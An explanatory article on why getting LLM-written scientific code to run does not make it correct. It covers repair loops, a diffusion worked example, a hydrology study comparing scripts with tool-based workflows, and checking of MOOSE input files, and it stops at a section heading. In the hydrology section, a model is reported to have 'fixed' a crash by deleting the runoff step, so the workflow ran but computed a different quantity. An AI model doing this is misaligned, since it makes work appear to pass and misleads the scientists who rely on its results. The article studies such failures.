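# Why fixing runtime errors does not make AI-written scientific code correct

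## What running a program does and does not show

Large language models (LLMs) write programs from descriptions in ordinary language. An agent is an LLM connected to tools that let it run its program, read the result and change the code. Scientists, some with little programming experience, use agents to analyse data, run simulations and solve equations numerically. Agents are good at getting a program to run, but a program that runs may still compute the wrong thing, and running it often doesn't reveal the error.

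An *execution error* is a fault that stops a program or keeps it from starting, such as a misspelt function name. It produces an error message. In Python, this message is a *traceback*, which gives the line where the program stopped and the kind of fault. A *conceptual error* is a fault in what the program computes, such as a wrong equation or unit, a false assumption about the system, or a result other than the *target quantity* (the number or field the user asked for). A *silent failure* occurs when a program finishes and gives plausible but wrong output.

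Many conceptual errors produce no error message. Modeling heat, flow and chemical reactions together requires choosing equations, boundary conditions and solver settings, and *False Summit and Silent Drift* (2026) points out that each choice can produce a simulation that runs without error but has the wrong physics. A conceptual error can also crash the program, as when a wrong sign in an equation makes a simulated temperature grow until it overflows, but the error message will then point to the overflow and not to the sign.

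A run without errors shows that the code is valid, the names it used were defined, the calls it made had acceptable arguments, and the program finished on this particular input. It also shows that the number came from a calculation, which matters because LLMs sometimes describe calculations they never performed. In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science*, Ran, Ma and colleagues (2026) addressed this by having models answer each of 436 textbook problems in atmospheric science with a Python function. An interpreter ran the function, and the answer counted as correct if it fell within 5% of a reference value. Invented calculations were rare, and only smaller models produced them. Telling right answers from wrong ones still required the reference values.

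### The repair loop

Arimbur (2026), in *How Many Tries Does It Take?*, tested nearly the simplest form of the repair loop. The model M receives a problem p and writes a program c₀. The test software runs c₀ with some tests in an isolated environment. If the program passes, the loop ends. If it fails, the software records the error message e₀ and sends it to the model with the original problem and the failed program. The model then writes a new program, c₁ = M(p, c₀, e₀), which the software also runs. Arimbur allowed four rounds of repair after the first attempt.

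In this set-up, e is the only information the model gets from the run, so what the loop can repair depends on what e contains and on the stopping rule. Arimbur's loop stopped when the tests passed. Scientific scripts often come without tests, so the natural rule is to stop when the script runs without crashing.

In *Toward Automated and Trustworthy Scientific Analysis and Visualization with LLM-Generated Code*, Chakroborti, Ding and Wan (2025) had LLMs write scripts to read and plot tables, satellite data and MRI scans. They sent error messages back to the model until the script ran without an error, for up to six rounds. They then sorted the scripts into correct, runnable but incorrect, and failed. The runnable but incorrect scripts were not repaired further because they produced no error message to send back.

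### Three repairs and a wrong answer

Suppose a scientist asks for the diffusion coefficient D of a random walk in a plane. Many particles start at the same point, and in each unit of time every particle takes a random step with mean 0 and variance 1 along each coordinate. D measures how fast the particles spread. Scientists usually estimate it from the mean squared displacement (MSD), the average over all particles of the squared distance from the start. For diffusion in d dimensions, the MSD grows with time t as MSD = 2dDt.

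The correct diffusion coefficient, D, is 0.5. The variances of independent steps add up, so after time t each coordinate has variance t, and the squared distance averages t + t = 2t. The slope is therefore 2, and the number of dimensions, d, is also 2, so D = slope/(2d) = 2/4 = 0.5.

An agent's first draft might look like this, with line numbers added:

```
 1  import numpy as np
 2
 3  def fit_slope(t, msd):
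 4      return np.polyfit(t, msd, 1)[0]
 5
 6  rng = np.random.default_rng(0)
 7  steps = rng.normal(0.0, 1.0, size=(20000, 100, 2))
 8  paths = np.cumsum(steps, axis=1)
 9  t = np.arange(1, 101)
10  msd = mean_sq_disp(paths)
11  slope = fit_slope(t, msd, 1)
12  print(slope
```

Line 7 draws 100 steps for each of 20,000 particles, line 8 adds them up into paths, and `fit_slope` fits a straight line to the MSD. Python checks the grammar of the whole file before it runs any of it, so the first run stops at once with a SyntaxError about the open bracket on line 12. The agent closes the bracket. The second run gets as far as line 10 and stops with a NameError, because the script contains no function called `mean_sq_disp`. The agent writes the calculation out in full:

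```
10  msd = np.mean(np.sum(paths**2, axis=2), axis=0)
```

The third run stops at line 11 with a TypeError because the call passes three arguments to `fit_slope`, which takes two. The agent deletes the extra argument. The fourth run finishes and prints a value within sampling noise of 2.0.

Runtime errors like these are easy to fix because each error message gives the location and type of fault. That narrows the search to about a line of code, and the next run shows whether the fault is gone. Sometimes the message also contains the correction. An agent in *A Hierarchical Multi-Agent System for Autonomous Discovery in Geoscientific Data Archives* (2026) requested ocean currents from a depth of 0 metres, but the data service rejected the request because its depths begin at 0.494 metres. The agent took that figure from the error message, and its corrected request succeeded.

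However, the disappearance of an error message is not strong evidence that the code is correct. The NameError shows only that `mean_sq_disp` is missing, not what the function should compute. If the agent had written a function that returned the mean distance instead of the mean squared distance, the error would still have gone away. A repair can therefore turn a crash into a silent failure, as researchers have found in hydrology scripts.

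*Reliability by Architecture* (2026) describes a more obvious case from the development of a system that writes input files for a physics simulator. The system regenerated a whole file to get rid of some warnings about events. This removed the warnings, but it also removed the event that drove the solver, so the simulator exited without taking any time steps. The developers then made the system start each repair from the existing file and check that the physical set-up was still there.

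### Which checks expose the wrong answer

The script prints 2.0, but the correct answer is 0.5. The agent never divided by 2d, so the script reports the slope of the MSD, which is the wrong target quantity. If the agent does divide but uses d = 3, perhaps because many textbook examples have particles moving in three dimensions, the script prints 0.333. The target quantity is then right, but a *modelling assumption*, a choice about the system that affects the result, is wrong. Python raises no error in either case.

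In principle, an agent could notice an odd result and trace it to its cause. *PRBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can reproduce published physics papers, found that they almost never did this when a run gave wrong output, or none at all, without an error.

Several sensible checks would not help much either:

| Check | D = 0.5 (correct) | D = 2.0 (slope) | D = 0.333 (d = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
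| The script finishes without an error | passes | passes | passes |
| The units are length squared per time | passes | passes | passes |
| More particles give the same answer | passes | passes | passes |
| 2dD gives back the measured slope, 2 | passes | fails (8) | passes |
| 2D equals the variance of one coordinate per unit time, 1 | passes | fails (4) | fails (0.667) |

A unit check cannot distinguish the slope from D, because both have units of length squared over time. Using more particles only makes the wrong number more precise. Substituting 2.0 for D in the MSD formula exposes the error, because with d = 2 the formula predicts a slope of 8 and the measured slope is 2. The same check misses the error in 0.333 if it uses the script's own value of d, because it multiplies by the same factor of 3 that the script divided by. The variance along a single coordinate, which the scientist gave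 in the request, exposes both errors because it should grow as 2Dt whatever the number of dimensions. A simpler check for 0.333 would be to compare d with the number of coordinates in the data, which is two.

The check in the last row works because it compares the output with a *reference* that does not depend on the agent's choices. This can be an exact solution, a trusted older program, an expert's solution or a measurement. Software testers call it an oracle. With a reference, the scientist can make a silent failure produce an error. For example, if a line in the script requires D to be within 0.02 of 0.5, any other value stops the script with an AssertionError, Python's message for a failed test. The repair loop can use this message, but it gets less information than before because the message identifies the test, not the missing division.

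Most research problems have no known exact solution, so researchers usually test the program on a simpler case that does. This is part of *verification*, which checks that the program solves its equations correctly. Whether those equations are right for the system is a separate question, addressed by *validation*, usually by comparing the program's results with measurements.

The script with d = 3 shows why a program needs both. For a walk in three dimensions, with variance 1 per coordinate as before, the slope is 3, so the script divides by 6 and prints 0.5, which is correct. The program has passed a fair test of verification, but it is still wrong for particles that move in a plane, and finding that error requires asking how the particles move. *Articulating Assumptions in AI-Generated Scientific Analyses through Task Decomposition* (2026) calls for a similar check in particle physics: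 beyond checking that the code runs, a physicist should be able to confirm that it matches the *specification*, the statement of the problem, and to inspect any assumption that the model added.

References can be wrong too. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) reports that both a published paper and the agent working from it left a term for the annihilation of defects out of an equation. Finding the omission took extensive testing and human reviewers who were looking for problems, because automated checks alone did not catch it.

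### What experiments on repair have measured

The loop became a research topic of its own in 2023. *Teaching Large Language Models to Self-Debug* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) introduced Self-Debugging, in which a model runs its program, explains the code in words, and uses the explanation and the result of the run to decide what to change. The method needed no extra training, only a few worked examples in the prompt. Where the model could run tests, accuracy rose by up to 12 percentage points. On database queries, which had no tests, Codex, an OpenAI model for code, gained the most, at two to three points, while GPT-4 gained less than half a point.

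Chen and colleagues also looked at which faults the method had fixed. When tests were available, 60–70% of the successful repairs were to programs that had run but given the wrong output. Models can therefore repair such faults if they are given evidence that the output is wrong. Most of these programs were already close to correct, and in some of the Python exercises the model only had to swap the order of the arguments or change their type.

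Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, compared repairing code with using the same number of model calls for fresh attempts. The gains from repair were modest and sometimes absent. For GPT-4 on a set of harder exercises, ten first drafts with one repair each did 1.05 times as well as fresh attempts alone, while two drafts with ten repairs each did 0.97 times as well.

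GPT-4's ability to repair code seemed to be limited by how well it diagnosed the errors. Olausson and colleagues took 40 failing programs written by GPT-4 and had human programmers explain what was wrong with them. GPT-4's repairs passed the tests 52.6% of the time when it worked from the human explanations and 33.3% of the time when it worked from its own. GPT-4 never expressed doubt in its explanations, though 32 out of 80 were obviously inaccurate, compared with 7 out of 80 for the humans.

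Newer models are better at repairing errors. Arimbur tested seven, most from 2024 and 2025, and repair raised the scores of all seven by 5 to 17 percentage points on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python exercises. Success still depended heavily on the kind of error. The models repaired about 77% of name errors and 66% of syntax errors, but only about 45% of assertion errors, in which the program ran but its output failed a test. On a second set, with shorter exercises, they repaired about 63% of assertion errors.

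Zhang and Kothari (2026) found a wider gap between fixing runtime errors and fixing wrong answers in *Unlocking LLM Code Correction with Iterative Feedback Loops*. They gave four models up to ten attempts each at the 32 exercises the models had most often failed. After a wrong answer, the model saw the input, its own output and the expected output, which is more than most scientists could supply. In Python, the models fixed 24 of 29 runtime errors and 192 of 572 wrong answers.

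Zhang and Kothari counted an error as fixed if the next attempt passed more tests than the one before, so a program whose crash was "fixed" may still have given wrong answers on some inputs. Runtime errors were also not always easy to fix, and in Java the models fixed only 4 of 17. Results varied widely between models. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, fixed 45 of its 75 wrong answers in Python, while the smaller GPT-4.1-mini fixed 53 of 222. Better reasoning evidently helps with conceptual errors when the model can see the expected output.

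All of these rates come from exercises with tests. Chakroborti and colleagues worked with scientific scripts and had no tests inside the repair loop. One of their remedies was to look up each variable's location in the data file and add it to the request. Many more scripts then ran, but the share of correct ones hardly rose, because the added information helped with finding the data, not with deciding what to do with them. The repair loop itself helped a good deal with satellite data, where many faults were wrong paths that the error messages exposed, but it helped little or not at all with MRI scans.

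Chakroborti and colleagues count it as progress when scripts produce wrong output instead of crashing, because wrong output is generally easier for a user to fix. That seems right for a garbled plot but doubtful for an incorrect diffusion coefficient of 0.333, which gives the user no reason to look for an error.

Their models were fairly small and ran on a local machine, and stronger models do far better. In the atmospheric science test by Ran and colleagues, GPT-5.5 got 97.6% of the answers right, and the weakest general-purpose model got 41.1%. The strongest models still had difficulty with problems whose conditions rule out the familiar method. The models tended to use it anyway, sometimes against explicit instructions. Like d = 3, this is a conceptual error that doesn't stop the code from running.

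### Errors in longer runs

An exercise fits in one file, but agents now work through dozens of commands in a row. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) followed errors through 1,794 runs of this kind in *Failure as a Process*. Seven models, most from 2025, worked on 89 command-line tasks, which involved general computing rather than science. A run counted as successful if its final state passed the tests.

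Of the 610 successful runs, 71% had recovered from at least one error. In each of the 1,184 failed runs, Zhao and colleagues identified the step after which the agent never recovered and counted all later steps as wasted. In 24% of the failed runs, the agent noticed that something was wrong but misdiagnosed it, and spent most of its wasted steps repairing the wrong cause. These runs accounted for 39% of all wasted steps, with a median of 21 wasted steps per run.

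An error can stay hidden even at the command line. In one run, the agent tried at its second step to move into the folder of a code repository. The command failed without printing anything, and the agent assumed it had worked. It then built an entire website in the wrong folder. The first error message came at step 23, when the agent tried to save its work and the version-control program Git reported that the folder was not a repository. Across the failed runs, the decisive error occurred at a median of step 7, and its first visible sign appeared at a median of about step 16.

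Missing messages explain only part of this. Visible signs of error were about as common in failed runs as in successful ones (72% and 74%), but agents responded to at least one of them in 92% of the successful runs and only 37% of the failed ones. The most common cause of decisive errors, at 30.7%, was an unchecked assumption about the task or the computer.

Zhao and colleagues also had another LLM read the runs step by step and flag those that could no longer succeed. It caught 18.2% of them when it knew only the task's name and 28.8% when it also had the requirements. For runs that failed because the agent ignored a requirement, the rate rose from 3% to 22%. Without the requirements, those runs showed almost no sign of the fault, just as an output of 2.0 looks fine to anyone who does not know that the scientist asked for D.

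## Hydrology scripts: repaired crashes that became wrong results

In *Can We Trust LLMs for Complex Earth System Model Analysis?*, Zhou, Qian and Leung (2026) of the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) measured how often fixing a crash leaves a script that runs but gives wrong results. They had six LLMs write Python scripts to analyse how water moves through land and rivers in simulations from the Energy Exascale Earth System Model (E3SM), the US Department of Energy's climate model. Most of the scripts crashed. When the researchers sent the error messages back, the LLMs got more than half of the crashed scripts to run, but only one in ten of those gave the right results.

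### Seven tasks, done in two ways

The data covered 1985 to 1989 and included monthly output from E3SM, streamflow measured at river gauges, and gridded estimates of rainfall, runoff and evapotranspiration (the water that returns to the air from soil and plants). The simplest of the seven tasks took three steps: load the gauge records, pick out six rivers and compute summary statistics. A 13-step task calculated the water balance (precipitation minus evapotranspiration minus runoff, or P − ET − Q) of six river basins. The longest took 23 steps and compared E3SM with four sets of observations.

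The six models were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Phi-4. Each attempted every task four times by writing a Python script and four times by writing a workflow. For the scripts, the model wrote the code from scratch, using a prompt that gave the file locations, variable names and grid layout. For the workflows, it received a catalogue of 24 analysis tools maintained by experts and listed which tools to run, in what order and with what settings. A program called ESFlow then ran the workflow. In total, the models wrote 168 scripts and 168 workflows.

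Zhou and colleagues graded each run by comparing it with a reference run whose output they had inspected by hand. A *success* matched the reference numbers exactly and included all the plots. A *silent failure* looked plausible but had different numbers. An *obvious failure* was wrong in a way that any scientist in the field would notice, such as a blank map. A *crash* was a run that stopped with an error or ended without a required file.

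Claude Haiku 4.5's water balance script hit an error when cutting the grid to the basin outlines and fell back on default values. Five of the six basins came out with the same precipitation, 1.73 mm a day, which was obviously wrong because they included both the Amazon and the much drier Orange basin in southern Africa. Because the script continued after the error instead of crashing, it never entered the repair loop.

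Only crashed runs did, for up to three rounds each. Silent and obvious failures kept their first grade.

### What repair did to the scripts

| Grade | Scripts, first attempt | Scripts, after repair | Workflows, first attempt | Workflows, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 9 | 15 | 137 | 143 |
| Silent failure | 27 | 66 | 8 | 8 |
| Obvious failure | 21 | 37 | 0 | 3 |
| Crash | 111 | 50 | 23 | 14 |

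After repair, 61 of the 111 crashed scripts produced output. Of those 61, 6 were correct, 39 were silent failures and 16 were obvious failures.

Successes therefore rose from 5% to 9% of all scripts. But more scripts also produced some output, and the share of these that were right fell from 16% (9 of 57) to 13% (15 of 118). With so few successes, that fall could easily be chance. The rise in silent failures from 27 to 66 is much less likely to be chance.

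Suppose a scientist throws away every obviously wrong result. After the first attempt, 36 results are left, of which 9 are right. After repair, 81 are left, of which 15 are right. The chance that a believable result is correct has dropped from one in four to less than one in five, and the scientist has lost the warning that a crash would have given.

### The errors behind the plausible results

Of the 27 silent failures on the first attempt, 24 came from wrong units, wrong averaging or weighting, or a wrong method.

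In the water balance task, GPT-5's basin averages were 1–2% off because its script did not weight each grid cell by its land fraction, the share of the cell that is land. E3SM divides the Earth's surface into grid cells, and those on the coast are partly ocean. Suppose a river basin covers 50 cells of equal size, one of which is half ocean, and 3 mm of water a day evaporates everywhere on its land. The average over the land is 3 mm a day. A script that leaves out the land fraction treats the ocean half of that cell as land where nothing evaporates, and gets 3 × 49.5/50 = 2.97 mm, which is 1% too low. GPT-5's figure had the right layout and would have passed a visual check.

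An average like 2.97 can be useful. The WGCM Infrastructure Panel, which works on data standards for comparing climate models, uses the term "partial mean" for an average over whole cells that counts zero wherever the chosen surface is absent. GPT-5's script computed something close to a partial mean, but the task called for an average over land.

*From FAIR to AWARE* (Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues, 2026) points out that GPT-5 had the information it needed. Its script found E3SM's cell-area variable, but nothing forced it to apply the land fraction as well. Kuznetsov and colleagues run their own agents on climate archives and have catalogued 28 incidents. In one, an agent located the correct cell-area data but didn't use it. In another, an agent subtracted past weather data from a model's future climate and treated the whole difference as climate change, although part of it was the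 model's bias. Both datasets were correct, and only a review caught the mistake.

Unit errors often came from converting only one of two datasets. Several AI models changed E3SM's evapotranspiration from millimetres per second to millimetres per day but left the satellite observations as they were. A day has 86,400 seconds, so the observed values were 86,400 times too small. Subtracting them from E3SM's values changed almost nothing, so the map meant to show E3SM's error showed its evapotranspiration instead.

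That comparison also required putting both datasets on the same grid. Several models used bilinear interpolation, which estimates each new value from the nearest old ones. This produces a smooth, believable map but can change the total amount of water. The models should have used conservative remapping, which preserves the total by weighting the old cells by how much they overlap each new cell.

In the simplest task, five of the six models averaged daily river flow into monthly values before looking for extremes. If a river flows at 100 cubic metres per second for 29 days and floods at 1,000 on the thirtieth, the monthly average is 130. A script that averages first will report a maximum of 130 instead of 1,000.

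### Whether repair adds errors or uncovers them

Zhou and colleagues sorted the unsuccessful runs by main cause, before and after repair. Among the scripts, averaging and weighting errors rose from 24 to 36, and method errors, such as a wrong formula or a missing step, rose from 5 to 34. They conclude that repair often "introduces or unmasks" such errors, but their experiment doesn't distinguish the errors that repair introduced from those it unmasked.

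Fixing a crash can uncover an error that was already in the script. Many scripts crashed because they tried to convert dates from E3SM's calendar, which has no leap years, to an ordinary calendar. A script that stops there never reaches the line that averages over a basin, so any wrong weights in that line can't affect the results until the crash is fixed.

Most of the crashed scripts may have been wrong before they were repaired, and the success rates fit this explanation. About 16% of the scripts that produced output at the first attempt were right, compared with 10% of the repaired ones. That is not a big gap, given that the scripts did worse on harder tasks and that crashed scripts probably came more often from those tasks.

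Repairs can also add errors, most clearly in the workflows. In three runs, Claude Haiku 4.5 repaired a crashed water balance workflow by removing the step that subtracts runoff, so the workflow ran but reported P − ET instead of P − ET − Q. Repairing a script could cause a similar error. One of GPT-5's scripts crashed because it tried to combine an array of 360 values with one of 720. There are several ways to make the arrays fit, and some of them pair values with the wrong places.

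Errors of method rose from 5 to 34, which suggests that repair introduced some of them, although longer tasks also have more steps to get wrong. Comparing each crashed script with its repaired version would show whether repair mostly adds errors or mostly uncovers existing ones. A scientist could concentrate on the changed lines if repair mostly adds errors, but would need to check the whole script if it mostly uncovers them.

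### Stronger models and shared mistakes

Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did best with the tools, but they also produced 26 of the 39 silent failures that resulted from repairing scripts. Zhou and colleagues suggest that more capable models make repaired code more convincing but not more correct.

The count alone is weak support for that. If all six models were alike, any three would produce about half of the 39, and a stronger model probably gets more of its crashed scripts to run, which gives it more chances to be wrong. A weaker model's script may stay broken or produce obviously wrong results, but then the user at least knows there is a problem. Still, all six models together made only six correct repairs, so the three strongest were much better at fixing crashes than at getting the hydrology right.

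Different models also made the same mistakes, as with the monthly averages. This makes it less reliable to give the task to two models and trust the result if they agree. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often 71 models shared errors on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies.

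AI-written hydrology scripts probably produce wrong results because the wrong choice is often a sensible default. Monthly averages are common in climate research, and the E3SM output in this study was monthly. The request may also leave the choice open. Zhou and colleagues' short description of the river flow task asks for "summary statistics" without mentioning daily or monthly values. A hydrologist would know that floods call for daily data, but a model that follows common practice may not consider that.

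Ran and colleagues tested for this directly. They took textbook problems in atmospheric science, changed a condition in each so that the familiar method no longer applied, and worked out in advance which wrong value that method would give. On the clearest of these problems, seven of the nine model configurations returned exactly that value. Better models made this mistake less often. Among problems whose original version a model could solve, the failure rate ranged from 3% to 36% across configurations.

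Better models should make fewer of these errors, but agreement between two of them is not strong evidence that both are right. Disagreement is more useful. A majority vote among the six models would have picked the wrong answer, but one model did not average the river flow first, so a scientist who compared all six results would have had a reason to investigate.

### Workflows built from checked tools

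The workflows did far better than the scripts, with 137 of 168 succeeding at the first attempt. The 24 tools contain about 5,000 lines of Python and have 92 settings between them, while a typical workflow is only 15 lines long. The LLM specifies the calculations and their order, and the tools determine how each one is done. For example, the tool that extracts basin averages applies the area weights, so the LLM can't omit them. ESFlow checks each workflow against the catalogue before running it, and if a step fails, it skips the steps that depend on it.

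Repair was also safer here. Of the nine crashed workflows that repair got running, six succeeded and three were the obvious failures from Claude Haiku 4.5. The LLM mainly had to name the right tools, files and settings, and when it got one wrong, the workflow often crashed with a message about that mistake. The three strongest models succeeded in 83 of their 84 runs at the first attempt and in all 84 after repair. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Phi-4 handled most of the shorter tasks but crashed on the two longest.

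All eight silent failures came from o4-mini, and repair did not fix them. In most of them, o4-mini treated "1985–1989" as a list of two years, so the tools loaded two years of data instead of five and ran normally. Checking the setting's type would not catch this mistake, because 1985 and 1989 are both valid years.

A badly written catalogue can cause errors that all models share. During development, the catalogue listed several evapotranspiration datasets without naming the variables in their files, and every LLM the researchers tested guessed the wrong name. They fixed this by keeping one dataset per variable and adding the variable's name to the catalogue.

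Settings are a bigger problem when there are more tools and more kinds of data. *TerraBench* (2026) tests agents on 403 Earth science tasks with 77 tools, and scores tool use separately from numerical results. Kuznetsov and colleagues found that agents were much better at choosing the right tool than at getting the right number. More than 84% of the numerical results fell outside the allowed tolerance, and a major cause was a wrong region, period or other setting.

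A model may also choose the wrong analysis or misread a correct result. Lee, Jourdain and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Grounded Tool Orchestration for LLM-Guided Scientific Analysis*, built tools for ParaView, a program that displays and analyses simulation data. The tools prevented calls to functions that don't exist and filled in steps that a generated script might leave out. Errors of strategy became less likely but did not disappear. The researchers also gave the model a short, expert-written guide to interpreting the results. The guide didn't change which tools the model chose, but it raised the accuracy of the model's interpretations from 41% to 91%, as long as the model received only the relevant entry rather than the whole guide.

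Fixed tools reliably give the same answer when an analysis is repeated. In *It's not the Language Model, it's the Tool*, Adamidis, Katrisioti and colleagues (2026) ran one analysis of the light emitted by a semiconductor four times on each of four platforms. On their own platform, the LLM called a tool that followed one researcher's exact procedure, and the results were identical every time. The three commercial platforms either produced different numbers with different methods from run to run or failed to produce valid results. However, if the researcher's procedure contains a mistake, the tool will repeat it in every run.

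### How far to trust the comparison

The gap between 5% and 82% at the first attempt comes partly from how Zhou and colleagues graded the runs. A script can use a slightly different but equally good method and never match the reference exactly. For example, one of GPT-5's method errors was to calculate grid cell areas from spherical geometry instead of using E3SM's own values. The difference might not matter in some analyses.

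The instructions published with PNNL's *ESFlow* also describe a looser test than the exact match in the paper. A workflow passes automatically if its key data file is within 1% of the reference, but this rule does not apply to scripts. On the journal's discussion page for *Can We Trust LLMs for Complex Earth System Model Analysis?*, a referee asked whether the researchers had checked every silent failure to rule out rounding differences and equivalent methods. Errors such as the missed floods are clearly real, but the 66 silent failures may include some results that a hydrologist would accept.

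The same referee pointed out that if the reference comes from the same tools as the workflows, a mistake in a tool will appear in both, and the two will still agree. The reference does seem to come from those tools, because PNNL identifies it in its instructions as the second run of Claude Opus 4.6 with the tools. A human reviewed it, but a high success rate still shows mainly that the LLMs used the tools as intended, not that the tools are correct.

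The scripts also had no access to the tools, so the comparison can't separate two advantages of the workflows. They could call checked code, and they kept the LLM from writing its own. A third group of scripts, free to import the 24 tools, would show how much each advantage contributes. If those scripts did nearly as well as the workflows, scientists could keep the flexibility of Python and still avoid most of these errors.

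Zhou and colleagues used one prompt for the scripts and acknowledge that a different prompt would have changed the failure rates. Their repair loop was also simpler than what many scientists now use. The models received only the error message, whereas an agent can open the data files, print intermediate values and look at its own plots. A scientist who takes part in the debugging might notice that one dataset is daily and the other monthly. That would probably prevent some of the silent failures, though not a 1% error at the coast.

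The study also had only seven tasks, all on rivers and land. The four runs of each task were not really independent, since the researchers used each model's least random setting, and o4-mini failed silently on all four of its water balance workflows. Kuznetsov and colleagues note that the estimate of how much tools help comes from this one study. Their own incidents support the more general point that agents make weighting and comparison errors that produce no error message.

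This approach also requires someone to have written the right tools. Adding an existing script to ESFlow takes only 10–15 lines of description. An LLM can also draft a new tool, which is easier to test than a long script because it does one thing. But research often needs an analysis that nobody has turned into a tool yet. When asked for one, some LLMs build a workflow from the tools already in the catalogue, and that workflow may answer a different question.

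Tools can also go out of date. If a new version of E3SM changes a variable or convention, an old tool may keep running but give wrong results. Zhou and colleagues recommend tying each version of the tools to a particular release of E3SM and testing them regularly against known results.

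## Multiphysics input files that run but state a different problem

In many engineering simulations, the user writes an input file that lists the equations, materials and boundary conditions, and an existing solver does the numerical work. As with PNNL's hydrology tools, an LLM that writes such a file produces little numerical code. But it still chooses the equations, and the solver will accept any valid set of them.

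In *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) had three LLMs write input files for 220 simulations of heat, flow, deformation and other processes. Some were *multiphysics* problems, in which several processes affect one another. Of the files that ran, 41–60% stated a different problem from the one requested.

### FEABench and the agents that followed

*FEABench* (Mudur, Cui and colleagues, 2025), an early test of LLMs on this kind of software, showed the gap. It used 15 problems from the tutorials for COMSOL Multiphysics, a commercial finite element program. Such programs divide an object into small pieces and solve the equations approximately on them. The answer to each problem was a single number, such as the temperature at a point in a heated cylinder. The LLM had to build the model through COMSOL's programming interface and export the number.

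The best agent, built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, generated 20 first attempts, chose the best and corrected it over 20 rounds using COMSOL's reply to each line. On average, 88% of the lines in its final solutions ran. This doesn't mean that 88% of the models worked, because one bad line can break everything that depends on it. The agent ranked its attempts by the share of lines that ran, with a bonus for exporting a value, so it mostly selected for code that ran.

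The agent produced a relevant value for only 2 of the 15 problems, and only one of those was within 10% of the correct answer. For that problem, the correct answer was 18.3 °C and the agent's was 20 °C, which is COMSOL's default temperature, so the agent probably hadn't solved it either. An LLM that screened the results accepted the value, although its instructions listed 20 °C as a default to reject.

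Mudur and colleagues also gave the problems to a Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent that wrote ordinary Python. Getting the code to run was now easy, but the agent had to set up the equations and the numerical method itself. It produced relevant values for 11 problems, and 4 of these were within 10% of the correct answer.

Newer agents do better. In *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?*, Shi and Zhang (2026) reran the 15 problems with four general coding agents. The best two, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, each solved five. The agent in *MarkovSim* (2026) came within 10% of the correct value in 16 of 18 runs on six problems, some from FEABench. Of the other two runs, one stopped without a result and one had an error of −198%, so its value was about the right size but had the wrong sign.

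Getting an input file to run has become much easier too. *MOOSEnger* (Li, Miller and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent for MOOSE, an open-source finite element platform from Idaho National Laboratory. The agent checks the names and cross-references in a draft input file, runs it and returns any errors to the LLM. With GPT-5.2, this raised the share of requests that led to a runnable file from 5% to 89.5%. Most benchmarks don't test whether the equations in such files are right. Of the six in Shi and Zhang's main comparison, only two compared the results with reference values.

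### How an input file lists the terms of an equation

Song and colleagues used MOOSE because its input files make the equations readable. Take water seeping through a block of rock. If K is the permeability of the rock, μ the viscosity of the water and p the pressure, Darcy's law gives the flow velocity as −(K/μ)∇p. Water doesn't build up anywhere in a steady flow, so the pressure must satisfy

−∇ · ((K/μ) ∇p) = 0.

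The finite element method uses a different form of this equation. It multiplies the equation by a test function ψ and integrates by parts over the block, which gives

∫ ∇ψ · (K/μ)∇p dΩ − ∫ ψ (K/μ)∇p · n dΓ = 0.

The first integral is over the block's volume and the second is over its surface, where n points outwards. The solver looks for the pressure that satisfies this *weak form* for every test function in a chosen set.

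A MOOSE input file has an object for each of these parts. A "Kernel" adds a volume integral, while a boundary condition either adds a surface integral or fixes the value at the surface. The physics of the seepage problem takes four objects:

```
[Kernels]
  [seepage]
    type = DarcyFluxPressure
    variable = p
  []
[]
[BCs]
  [inlet]
    type = DirichletBC
    boundary = left
    variable = p
    value = 1e6
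  []
  [outlet]
    type = DirichletBC
    boundary = right
    variable = p
    value = 0
  []
[]
[Materials]
  [rock]
    type = GenericConstantMaterial
    prop_names = conductivity
    prop_values = 1e-9
  []
[]
```

The Kernel supplies the volume integral and takes K/μ from the material's conductivity. The two boundary conditions fix the pressure on the left and right. The file sets no condition on the top and bottom, where the surface integral is therefore zero, so no water crosses them.

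Suppose an LLM leaves out the `outlet` object. The right side is then sealed as well, so the pressure is 1,000,000 everywhere and nothing flows. MOOSE reports no error because a sealed side is a valid boundary condition.

A wrong coefficient can be even harder to notice. If the LLM writes a conductivity of 1 instead of 10⁻⁹, the flow velocity is a billion times too high, but the pressure still falls in a straight line from left to right, and its plot looks exactly the same.

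### Reading the equation back

Song and colleagues' checker uses a table to look up what each object in the file adds to the equation. From this it rebuilds the file's specification: the terms with their coefficients, the boundary and initial conditions, whether the problem is steady or changes with time, and the size of the domain. It doesn't run the solver or ask an LLM to judge the file.

It then compares each item with a reference specification and marks it as satisfied, violated or unresolved. In the seepage file, a missing outlet or a conductivity of 1 would be a violation. Numbers must agree to within one part in a million. The checker marks an item as unresolved if it can't recover a value, doesn't recognize an object, or can't determine whether two differently written formulas are equal. A file passes only if every item is satisfied.

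There are many ways to write the same problem, so the checker simplifies both specifications before comparing them. For example, it adds up two diffusion terms that act on the same variable in the same place.

Song and colleagues tested the checker on edited copies of 220 expert input files. Some edits left the problem unchanged, such as renaming a variable, reordering blocks or splitting a term in two. The checker accepted all 962 of these, whereas a plain comparison of the objects and their values would have rejected 742. Another 1,313 edits changed the problem, for example by doubling a coefficient, deleting a term or reversing the sign of a reaction. The checker accepted none of these. It flagged 1,286 as violations, marked 9 as unresolved and couldn't rebuild an equation for the other 18.

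The researchers also ran a sample of the edited files in MOOSE. All 77 harmless edits left the solution unchanged, and of the 80 harmful edits they could compare, 75 changed it. This is good evidence that the checker works on the kinds of edits its designers anticipated, in files it was built to read, but LLMs make less orderly mistakes.

The method should also work for other software in which users write out the equation's terms, such as FEniCS and FreeFEM. It would need a different design for OpenFOAM, a widely used fluid flow program, because OpenFOAM's input doesn't show the weak form directly.

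### How many runnable files stated another problem

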